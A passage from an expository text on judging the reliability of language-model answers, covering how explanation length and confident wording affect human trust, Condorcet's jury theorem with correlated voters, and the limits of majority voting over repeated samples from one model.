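The pharmacist usually sees only the text, not these probabilities. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how 301 participants judged answers from the text alone. A model first chose an answer and then wrote an explanation for it. Participants read the question and the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In one experiment, with 179 of the participants, the explanations had three lengths and three levels of verbal certainty.

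Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. The experimenters controlled the length, so a long explanation was as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one. Length by itself therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have affected people's confidence.

People also overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. Some of that may be reasonable, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, fewer than someone used to easier questions would expect. But the difficulty of the questions can't explain the effect of length. People's estimates became more accurate when the wording of the explanations matched the model's own confidence.

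When the length of a reasoning chain is left to the model, longer chains are more often wrong, so trusting them more is counterproductive. However, Steyvers and colleagues tested only explanations written for readers, which differ from reasoning chains.

### Confident wording and missing steps

A confident tone can also make readers less critical. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one reasoning chain in which a model judged whether the behavior in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some chains were sound, and others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the wording, from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "clear").

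Participants reported an error in the reasoning in 50.4% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their trust in the model barely changed, at 2.6, 2.7 and 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Confident wording therefore seems to have reduced scrutiny without increasing trust in the model.

These percentages appear to include error-free chains, because their average is well below the 58% of flawed chains that participants flagged. Confident wording may have made people less likely to report an error whether or not one existed, so the ten-point drop isn't a direct measure of missed errors.

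The type of error made a larger difference. Participants flagged 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound chains. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound chain. The pharmacist may therefore wrongly trust a chain whose forty steps are all correct but leave out a check of the patient's kidney function.

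Having another model read the chain catches only some of the errors. Park and colleagues gave the same chains to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. Human inattention therefore doesn't fully explain the participants' difficulty.

Repeating the check did not solve the problem. The researchers ran it five times on each chain in a smaller set. A single run found a missing step 28.4% of the time. If the runs had been independent, at least one of the five would have found a missing step in 81% of the chains, but this happened in only 42%. When one run failed to find a missing step, the others usually failed too, so five runs did only about as well as 1.6 independent runs would have.

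Changing the question made more difference. With a general question about errors, the check flagged 31% of chains with a missing step and 20% of sound ones, so passing it has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.69, or about 1.2, in favor of a chain with no missing step. When the prompt listed the types of error to look for, the check caught 79% of the missing steps with the same rate of false alarms, which raises the ratio to 3.8. A prompt aimed at missing steps caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound chains. Passing that check has a likelihood ratio of 5, whereas passing the general one five times would give only 2.1, even if the runs were independent.

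## Majority votes when the voters err together

Running the same check on a chain five times added little, because the runs tended to miss the same errors. A majority vote also adds little when the voters tend to make the same errors. Mathematicians have studied this problem in juries and electorates for more than two centuries, and their results apply to any vote, including one among repeated answers from a single language model.

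### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- *Competence*: every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is more than one half.
- *Independence*: whether one voter is right gives no clue about whether another is.

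It follows that the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For *n* voters it is

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every *j* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* voters are right. Nine voters who are each right with probability 0.7 produce a correct majority with probability 0.90, and 25 such voters with probability 0.98. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the truth 70% of the time. In a long series of tosses, the share of correct ones settles near 70%, which is safely above half.

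Votes can be dependent even in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence one another may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room.

### Two kinds of question

Suppose that on 80% of questions each voter is right with probability 0.8, and on the other 20% something misleads them all, so each is right with probability only 0.3. Average accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. On any one question, the voters err independently.

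The votes are still dependent for someone who doesn't know which kind of question it is. Learning that the first voter is wrong raises the probability that the question is misleading from 20% to 47%, and lowers the probability that the next voter is right from 70% to 57%.

A majority of nine is right on 98% of the ordinary questions but on only 10% of the misleading ones. Overall, its accuracy is

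0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.099 = 0.804

compared with 0.90 under full independence. Adding more voters hardly helps:

| Voters | Every question alike (0.7) | Ordinary and misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.760 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| 13 | 0.938 | 0.807 |
| 25 | 0.983 | 0.803 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.800 |

In a very large group, the majority is right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one, so its accuracy equals the share of ordinary questions. Accuracy peaks at 13 voters and then declines slightly, because a majority of 13 already gets nearly all the ordinary questions right, and the main effect of adding voters is that the group gets wrong the misleading questions that a smaller group sometimes gets right by luck.

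### When all jurors have the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show why such a limit is likely in a courtroom. Condorcet's independence assumption would suit jurors who each found a separate piece of evidence, but real jurors all hear the same evidence, and adding jurors doesn't add to it. In one of the paper's examples, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, so every juror may reason well and still convict.

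In their model, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. The votes are independent given the evidence, but not given the truth alone. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty" will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

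Dietrich and List then define competence by the evidence instead of the truth. For any body of evidence there is a best possible reading, the verdict that an ideal observer would reach without knowing the truth. Each juror must have a better than even chance of agreeing with that verdict. As the jury grows, the majority becomes certain to match the ideal observer, and its probability of being right converges to

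P(the evidence points the right way)

Voting removes the jurors' individual mistakes in reading the evidence, but not faults in the evidence itself. In the running example, the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, so the limit on the majority's accuracy is 0.80, even if every juror reads the evidence perfectly.

The same reasoning limits how strongly a verdict can support guilt. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the evidence points the right way 80% of the time in either case, and each juror has the same chance of matching the ideal reading of the evidence, whatever that evidence is. A unanimous "guilty" vote can then raise the probability of guilt to at most 80%. If conviction requires 95%, no jury of any size could justify it. Dietrich and List point out that even ten million unanimous jurors might not be enough.

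For repeated answers from one model, the shared evidence would be the prompt and whatever the model learned in training, so a similar limit applies.

### Other common causes

Voters also share influences other than evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant on a sunny day. The weather has nothing to do with guilt, but it makes their verdicts correlated.

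Their remedy is to define the *problem* as the truth plus every common cause of the votes, including the evidence and the weather. Given the problem, the votes are independent, provided that no voter influences another and the truth is not an effect of things that the voters observed separately. The last condition excludes cases such as one in which two agents each watch one suspect, and the suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon. Someone who knows that no meeting took place, but that the first agent expected one, can infer that the first suspect left home and the second did not, so the second agent probably expected no meeting. Knowing the truth therefore makes one agent's opinion informative about the other's, even though the agents had no common source.

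Conditioning on the whole problem makes it more plausible that voters are independent, but less plausible that they are competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong. People may usually be right about guilt in general, but not in cases where every witness lies convincingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, because independence requires a detailed description of the case and competence requires a vague one.

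Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore allow for hard problems. In their theorem, each voter is right with probability *p* on easy problems and 1 − *p* on hard ones. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy converges to the share of easy problems, and it rises steadily if easy problems are more common than hard ones. They defend this condition by arguing that a voter who noticed being wrong more often than right could reverse every opinion. But they warn that larger groups can do worse if the two accuracies are not equally far from one half. In the running example, accuracy falls after 13 voters because the accuracy on easy problems, 0.8, is 0.3 above one half, while the accuracy on hard problems, 0.3, is only 0.2 below it.

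The limit can apply even to mathematical questions, where the information given settles the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a very large group of mathematicians could be wrong about a conjecture, because an argument can mislead everyone who considers it. Similarly, most readers may misunderstand the wording of a word problem that contains all the facts they need.

### Leaders, contagion and large groups that succeed

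Voters can also depend on one another directly. In 1989 Philip Boland, partly with Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong, studied majorities with an opinion leader, whose judgment every other voter copies with some probability. Say that the leader and the voters are each right with probability 0.7, and that a voter copies the leader with probability *r* and otherwise decides independently. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability

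(1 − *r*) × 0.7

If *r* is 0.2, each of the other voters has a 0.56 chance of being right when the leader is wrong. A large enough group then outvotes the leader's mistakes, and its accuracy approaches 1 as it grows. If *r* is 0.4, that chance falls to 0.42, so a very large group repeats nearly all of the leader's mistakes and is right only about 70% of the time, no more often than a single voter. The threshold between these two outcomes is *r* = 2/7, or about 29%. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of model to voters of unequal competence.

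*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews other early work on dependence. Sven Berg in 1993 and Krishna Ladha in 1995 modeled opinions that spread like an infection. In one version, called a Pólya urn, seven white balls stand for right votes and three black balls for wrong ones. Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another of the same color, so early votes influence all later ones. Each voter is still right with probability 0.7, but the majority's accuracy approaches 0.91 instead of 1 as the number of voters grows. In another version, voters keep the balls they draw, so each right vote makes the next one slightly less likely to be right. Errors then tend to cancel, and the majority's accuracy still approaches Condorcet's limit of 1.

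Ladha showed in 1992 that the limit also holds if the average covariance between voters is small enough. *Covariance* measures how much two voters' errors occur together, and dividing it by the variance of a single vote gives the correlation. Pivato proves a more general result, which also covers votes between several options and averages of numerical estimates. A large group will find the right answer if its voters tend towards it and the average covariance between their errors shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

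For example, suppose voters come in families of ten, and each family votes as a block. A thousand such voters are equivalent to a hundred independent ones, and a million to a hundred thousand. Each voter errs together with nine others, who make up a smaller share of the electorate as it grows. Pivato shows that social networks can meet the condition if they are not too densely connected, and that discussion before the vote does no harm in the limit of many voters if nobody is too influential.

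When some questions are ordinary and others misleading, by contrast, the covariance between any two voters is 0.04 regardless of group size. Each new voter shares the cause of error with all the existing ones. Repeated samples from one model resemble this case more than they resemble the families.

### Why the correlation does not settle the matter

In general, you can't work out how often a majority will be right by converting the correlation between voters into an effective number of independent voters and looking up the accuracy of a majority of that many. The table compares three sets of questions, each with an average accuracy of 0.7. Voters err independently on any one question.

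| Each voter's accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number of nine voters | Majority of nine | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every question | 0 | 9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.8 on 80%, 0.3 on 20% | 0.19 | 3.6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.967 on 36%, 0.55 on 64% | 0.19 | 3.6 | 0.76 | 1 |

The last two sets have the same correlation and the same effective number, which rises from 3.6 to 5.25 as the group grows without limit. But the accuracy of the majority falls from 0.804 to 0.800 in the set where some questions mislead the voters, and rises from 0.76 to 1 in the set where none do. When no question misleads the voters, a large enough group gets every question right, even if many questions are close to a coin toss.

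The effective number describes the precision of an average, such as the share of voters who are right, which depends only on how often pairs of voters err together. A majority fails when more than half of the voters err together. Many patterns of joint error can have the same pairwise rate, so the effective number doesn't determine how often a majority fails.

Positive correlation can even make a majority vote more accurate. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes a panel of three in which all are right on 50% of questions, exactly two on 30%, and none on 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two is 0.52, so the three have an effective number of only 1.5. Yet their majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three independent advisers. This is because exactly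 two advisers never err together. When one errs, the other two outvote it, and when all three err, the result is no worse than if only two had.

A correlation does determine the limit if one assumes enough about the rest of the pattern. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which each vote depends on a hidden score. Part of the score is common to all voters and part is individual, and both follow a bell curve. If the hidden scores have a correlation of ρ, the error of a very large majority is

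Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) ÷ √ρ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With *p* = 0.7, the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 0.88 if ρ is 0.2, or 0.77 if ρ is 0.5. These figures rely on the bell curve. They would not apply to the third set of questions in the table, where the errors are correlated and the limit is still 1.

### When everyone agrees

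Nine independent voters with an accuracy of 0.7 are all right on 4.0% of questions and all wrong on 0.002%. When they agree unanimously, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.9995. With ordinary and misleading questions, the nine are all right on 10.7% of questions and all wrong on 0.81%, which gives

0.107 ÷ (0.107 + 0.0081) = 0.93

When voters err together, they agree unanimously almost three times as often as independent voters would, and their unanimous answers are much less reliable. They are unanimously wrong on about one question in 124, compared with one in 51,000 for independent voters.

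In this example, unanimity does become more convincing in larger groups, and a unanimous answer from 25 voters has a 0.99 probability of being right. This is because voters agree more on ordinary questions, where 80% choose the right answer, than on misleading ones, where 70% choose the wrong one. With a thousand voters, someone who knew these rates could do better than the majority by rejecting its answer whenever only about 700 agreed. Pivato cites a 1984 result by Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman that such rules, in which more votes for an answer can count against it, sometimes beat majority voting. But if misled voters agreed as strongly as well-informed ones, as in the jury that could never prove guilt beyond a probability of 0.80, the size of the majority would not distinguish the two cases.

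Unanimity can also become less convincing as the group grows, if a systematic failure is possible. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues examined this effect in *Too good to be true* (2016), and Sasahara and colleagues call it the "paradox of unanimity".

A small change to Condorcet's example produces the effect. Say that on 99% of questions the voters are independent and right with probability 0.7. On the remaining 1% the procedure is broken, perhaps because a misprint makes one answer look obvious, and everyone gives the same answer, which is right half the time. If *n* voters agree, the probability that they are right is

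(0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.005) ÷ (0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01)

This rises to 0.96 for five voters, then falls to 0.90 for nine and 0.54 for twenty. Twenty independent voters of this quality would all be right on fewer than one in a thousand questions, so when twenty do agree, a broken procedure is the more likely explanation. Agreement adds doubt here because we know the voters are imperfect. If a question were so easy that each voter was right with probability 0.999, twenty matching answers would not be unusual.

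Li and Hai find a related effect in committees that approve or reject proposals. If members' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be a sign that the proposal is bad.

### How much disagreement to expect

If too little disagreement is a warning, one needs to know how much is normal. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often independent advisers should visibly split, which they define as at least two votes on each side. For *K* advisers (four or more) with accuracy *p*, and *q* = 1 − *p*, it is

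P(split) = 1 − *q*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kq* + *p*)

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Nine independent advisers with an accuracy of 0.7 should split on 80% of questions. Even twenty advisers with an accuracy of 0.9 should split on about 61%, although their majority is almost never wrong. Disagreement therefore doesn't show that a panel has failed. If each adviser's accuracy is below 0.8, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. At an accuracy of 0.7, this first happens with 14 advisers.

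The size of the split still matters for a particular answer. Under independence, a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability

1 ÷ (1 + (*q*/*p*)ᵈ)

so at an accuracy of 0.7, a vote of 8 to 6 has the same weight as two advisers who agree, 0.845. The twelve other votes cancel.

Sasahara and colleagues say a panel has a *dissent deficit* when it splits less often than the formula predicts. They simulated panels of 14 advisers, each with an accuracy of 0.7, using hidden scores like those of Li and Hai. Independent panels should split on 95% of questions, but the simulated panels split on 82.5% when the scores had a correlation of 0.2 and on 63% when it was 0.5. Independent panels should make a unanimous mistake once in twenty million questions. The simulated panels made one about once in 2,000 questions at a correlation of 0.2 and once in 66 at 0.5.

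To apply the test, one estimates the advisers' accuracy on questions with known answers, calculates how often they would split if they voted independently, and compares that rate with the observed one. Dependence can also increase splits, so more splits than expected can be a sign of dependence too. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of four with positively correlated votes that splits on 40% of questions, compared with 26% under independence.

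Sasahara and colleagues also warn that differences in difficulty can look like dependence, because advisers naturally agree on easy questions. The two uneven sets of questions in the earlier table show this effect. Nine voters should split on 80% of questions if all questions are alike, but they split on 61% when a fifth of the questions are misleading, and on 62% when some are very easy and the rest are nearly coin tosses. These rates are almost the same, but adding voters will eventually correct all the mistakes in the second set and never correct the misleading fifth of the first. The formula also gives the same result for an accuracy of 0.3 as for 0.7, so the split rate on a single kind of question can't show whether the majority is usually right or usually wrong. Finding that out requires checking a sample of the answers.

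## Self-consistency voting over many chains from one model

Self-consistency runs one model several times on the same prompt and takes a vote on the answers. The runs can't copy each other because none has access to another's output. But if the model is wrong about something the question depends on, most runs will be wrong about it too, like the voters in the previous section who all faced the same misleading questions. Adding more runs gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, whether or not that answer is right.

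### Independent draws with linked errors

For a fixed prompt and sampling settings, a model's probabilities of reaching each possible answer make up its *answer distribution*, and each new chain is an independent draw from it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested this independence on a public collection of samples from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model. In each of five sessions, the model had answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. If samples from the same session shared anything beyond the problem, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance would explain. The rates hardly varied more than that, and the correlation between samples within a problem was only 0.0007. But for someone who doesn't know how hard each problem is for the model, the correlation between two samples for the same problem was 0.40.

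When a wrong answer wins the vote, the samples may agree because the model has a fixed tendency to give that answer to that question, or because the samples are linked in some further way. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated these tendencies for each question from some runs, then simulated independent draws to predict the agreement in another run. The simulations reproduced nearly all of the agreement for five open models. For GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to 93% of it on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on mathematics. However, the GPT-4.1 samples came from many people who ran the model separately, and differences between their runs could account for the rest.

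Newer models also make errors that cluster by question. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, pairs each question with two different sets of documents. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had got the first wrong, and GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely. The study attributes most of the errors to false beliefs. The ratio alone can't establish this, though it may be right, because a model that guesses at random on hard questions and answers easy ones correctly would also make errors that cluster by question.

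The draws are independent only if the model writes each chain separately. Some programs save time by asking the model for an answer at several points in one chain and stopping when the answer no longer changes. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that these answers share most of their reasoning, so they tend to be wrong together.

In eight of the ten fresh attempts, the model answered "yes", the drugs were safe. If the pharmacist initially treated every possible share of yes answers as equally likely, this result gives a 97% probability that "yes" is the model's modal answer. With eighty out of a hundred, that probability would be practically 1. Neither figure is the probability that the drugs are safe, which also depends on how often the model's modal answers to such questions are right.

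### The modal-answer ceiling

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other answers the remaining 20%. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most common wrong answer becomes almost certain to win. A very large vote would therefore do worse than a single sample. If the right answer to another question also had a probability of 30% but no wrong answer had more than 10%, a very large vote would almost always be right.

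On any one question without a tie for first place, the vote's accuracy therefore approaches either 1 or 0. Over a whole set of questions, this gives

accuracy of a very large vote = share of questions whose modal answer is right

Bay and Yearick call this limit the *modal ceiling*. More samples bring the vote closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, describe voting as a "mode amplifier" and give a bound on how quickly it works. If the leading wrong answer has probability *u* and the right answer has probability *v*, the chance that a vote over *b* samples returns the right answer is at most

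[1 − (√*u* − √*v*)²]ᵇ

With *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.3, this bound is 8% for 100 samples and 0.6% for 200. A similar bound limits the chance of a wrong result when the right answer leads, so voting over more samples makes both accidental mistakes and accidental successes rarer.

In the Llama 3.2 1B samples, a single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting over about 64 samples raised accuracy to 45%, and adding more changed little. At least one of the 256 samples was right on 88% of the problems. On the 43% of problems that make up the difference, the model reached the right answer at least once, but a wrong one was more common.

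The right answer got more than half of the votes on only 20% of the problems, so on more than half of the problems that voting got right, each sample was more likely to be wrong than right. Condorcet's theorem, which assumes two possible answers, would predict that voting fails on those problems. Voting succeeded because the wrong answers were scattered, which is the hypothesis behind the original method.

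The ceiling depends on both the model and the sampling *temperature*, which controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that higher temperatures made single samples less accurate but raised the accuracy of large votes, with the best results often near a temperature of 1. With few samples, lower temperatures worked better. A likely reason is that an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. At a higher temperature, an answer that many unlikely chains reach can overtake one that a few likely chains reach, but it takes more samples to see which answer leads.

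### A different limit on measuring accuracy

Bay and Yearick distinguish the modal ceiling from a limit on measuring a model's average accuracy. A tester can take many samples for each problem, but these samples share the problem's difficulty. If ρ is the correlation between samples for the same problem, the effective-number formula implies that any number of them gives no more information than 1/ρ independent samples.

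For Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics, ρ was 0.47, which gives a limit of 2.1 effective samples per problem. Ten thousand samples on each of 100 problems therefore estimate the model's average accuracy about as precisely as one sample on each of 210 problems. The repeated samples measure the success rate on those 100 problems almost exactly, but the tester doesn't know how typical the problems are.

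This limit does not determine how often a vote is right. On the same samples, voting leveled off at 87% accuracy, although at least one sample was right on every problem. The correlation of 0.47 is not enough to calculate that accuracy, because it is based only on whether each sample is right, while a vote also depends on whether the wrong samples give the same answer.

### Average gains and individual losses

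Voting often raises accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which a vote over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. Li and Long found that nine votes did better than one for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, although the differences for GPT-4.1 mini were too small to show which was better. The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, which cannot be true of every question.

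Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy on individual questions. Two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, answered the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, with about 64 samples per question. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

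Both results can hold because the gains were larger than the losses. Voting can lose at most 10 percentage points on a question where the model is right 10% of the time and a wrong answer usually wins, but it can gain 60 where the right answer leads with 40%. The largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 70. The share of questions that voting harmed therefore makes its total effect look worse than it was. Llama was barely better than random guessing, which would get 25% of these four-option questions right.

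With better models, the most common answer is wrong on fewer questions, but the same limit applies. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests. A vote over 16 samples was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, all 16 samples were wrong in 57% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have produced the right answer.

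Ma and Zhang then sampled eight more chains from the same model and replaced the original answer only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different one. This rarely happened, and seven or more never did. If 16 samples have already found the modal answer, eight more draws from the same distribution will seldom favor another, so this stability is not evidence that the first vote was right.

Results improved more when the same models wrote programs to solve the problems and software ran them. When at least six of eight runs gave the same new answer, using it corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Ma and Zhang note that they did not isolate running the code as the cause of the improvement.

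### Errors that every sample repeats

Sometimes all of a model's samples agree on a wrong answer, so that answer wins the vote. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error *self-consistent* if 15 random samples and the answer produced by always choosing the most probable next token all give the same wrong answer, even if the wording differs. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions for nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

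This trend makes agreement less useful for catching mistakes. As a model improves, the errors that disagreement would have exposed disappear first, so the errors that remain are more often unanimous. However, the study used old models and does not show that the trend continues in current ones.

Tan and colleagues also tested *semantic entropy*, a measure of how widely the meanings of sampled answers vary. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 82% to 92% of the time when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were self-consistent. Random ordering would score 50%. This poor result follows almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples fully agreed, which left no disagreement to measure. More tellingly, methods that do not use agreement also did worse on these errors. Classifiers trained on the models' internal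 activity lost 6 to 18 percentage points.

### How strongly agreement supports an answer

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested on a larger scale whether agreement among samples predicts correctness. As part of a graduate course, 53 people ran models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond and on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. They drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in all. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation between agreement and whether the winning answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

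On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's sampled answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the winning answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less and were slightly more accurate. Neither model was instructed to reason step by step, so the 48% does not describe votes over long reasoning chains. On the same questions, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate at high agreement was 39% without that instruction and 28% with it.

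Part of the agreement also had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, GPT-4.1's most common choice had the same content as before on only 56% of 48 questions. Fifty votes for option C may therefore partly reflect a tendency to choose C regardless of its content.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind current models, so newer evidence matters more. Ding ran a small check on three Claude models, sampling ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus was right on only 58% of the questions, which seems low for a model of its generation, so the setup may not reflect normal use.

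Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) ran a larger test of newer models in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from 800 finance problems and checked whether the answers stayed the same under changes such as rewording, translation and reordered options. This tests consistency more broadly than sampling one prompt repeatedly. The models were right in 91% of cases. Answers with a consistency score of at least 0.8 were wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the rest. But 60% of the errors had high consistency, because nearly all the answers did.

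The table gives the likelihood ratio of high agreement for several models, calculated from these rates. Agreement or consistency of at least 0.8 counts as high. The last row comes from the finance study and the others from Ding's audit of GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Right overall | High agreement | Wrong when agreement is high | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
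| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 88% | 36% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 90% | 6% | 1.5 |

In every row, high agreement less than doubles the odds that the answer is right. Someone who treated forty matching answers out of fifty as forty separate experts would be practically certain of the answer. The finance answers deserve much more trust than GPT-4.1's science answers, but mainly because the models were better at the finance questions regardless of agreement.

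Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. In the finance study, low consistency had a likelihood ratio of 0.19, so it divided the odds that an answer was right by about five, while high consistency multiplied them by only 1.5. A pharmacist who asks a model the same question ten times and gets a five-to-five split has reason to distrust it on that question. Ten matching answers would justify a smaller increase in trust.

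### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Voting works by outvoting scattered mistakes, so it should work less well if reasoning makes a model's mistakes more similar. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested this on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a reasoning chain. Each model uses the same weights in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain differences between the modes. Each model answered each of 1,171 problems, drawn from five collections, eight times per mode.

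The study measures similarity with a *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If *n* of the samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index is

Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)]

For example, if four of six wrong answers are 12, one is 15 and one is 20, the index is 4 × 3 ÷ (6 × 5) = 0.4. If three wrong values had two votes each, it would be 0.2.

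Reasoning raised the average index in all ten pairings of a model with a collection, by a median of 0.13. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on competition mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes were wrong on different sets of problems. The problems that the models still got wrong with reasoning may have more tempting wrong answers. To allow for this, the study repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

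If reasoning had no effect, all ten comparisons would show an increase by chance about one time in a thousand. But this calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, and they come from only two closely related models. The study notes this and relies instead on the fact that both models showed an increase on all five collections. Testing other model families would be more valuable than testing these two models on more collections.

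The cost to voting was small. On competition mathematics, going from one sample to a vote over eight added 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for models without reasoning. But the reasoning models had fewer errors left to correct. The fair comparison is the share of possible improvement that voting achieved:

(accuracy with eight samples − accuracy with one) ÷ (1 − accuracy with one)

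This was 25% for both groups. On the other four collections, it was 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

Reasoning affects voting in two opposing ways. Wrong answers match each other more often, which makes it harder for a right answer in the minority to win. But the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right also fell, from 37% to 14%, and these are nearly the only problems where the vote can depend on how the errors are distributed. On these problems, voting still found the right answer in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for other models, a difference that could be due to chance.

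Agreement may nevertheless become weaker evidence. A match between two samples supports their answer because wrong samples often differ. The more often wrong samples match, the weaker this evidence is. This may be why, as noted earlier, agreement separated right from wrong answers slightly less well with reasoning on.

### Weighting votes by confidence

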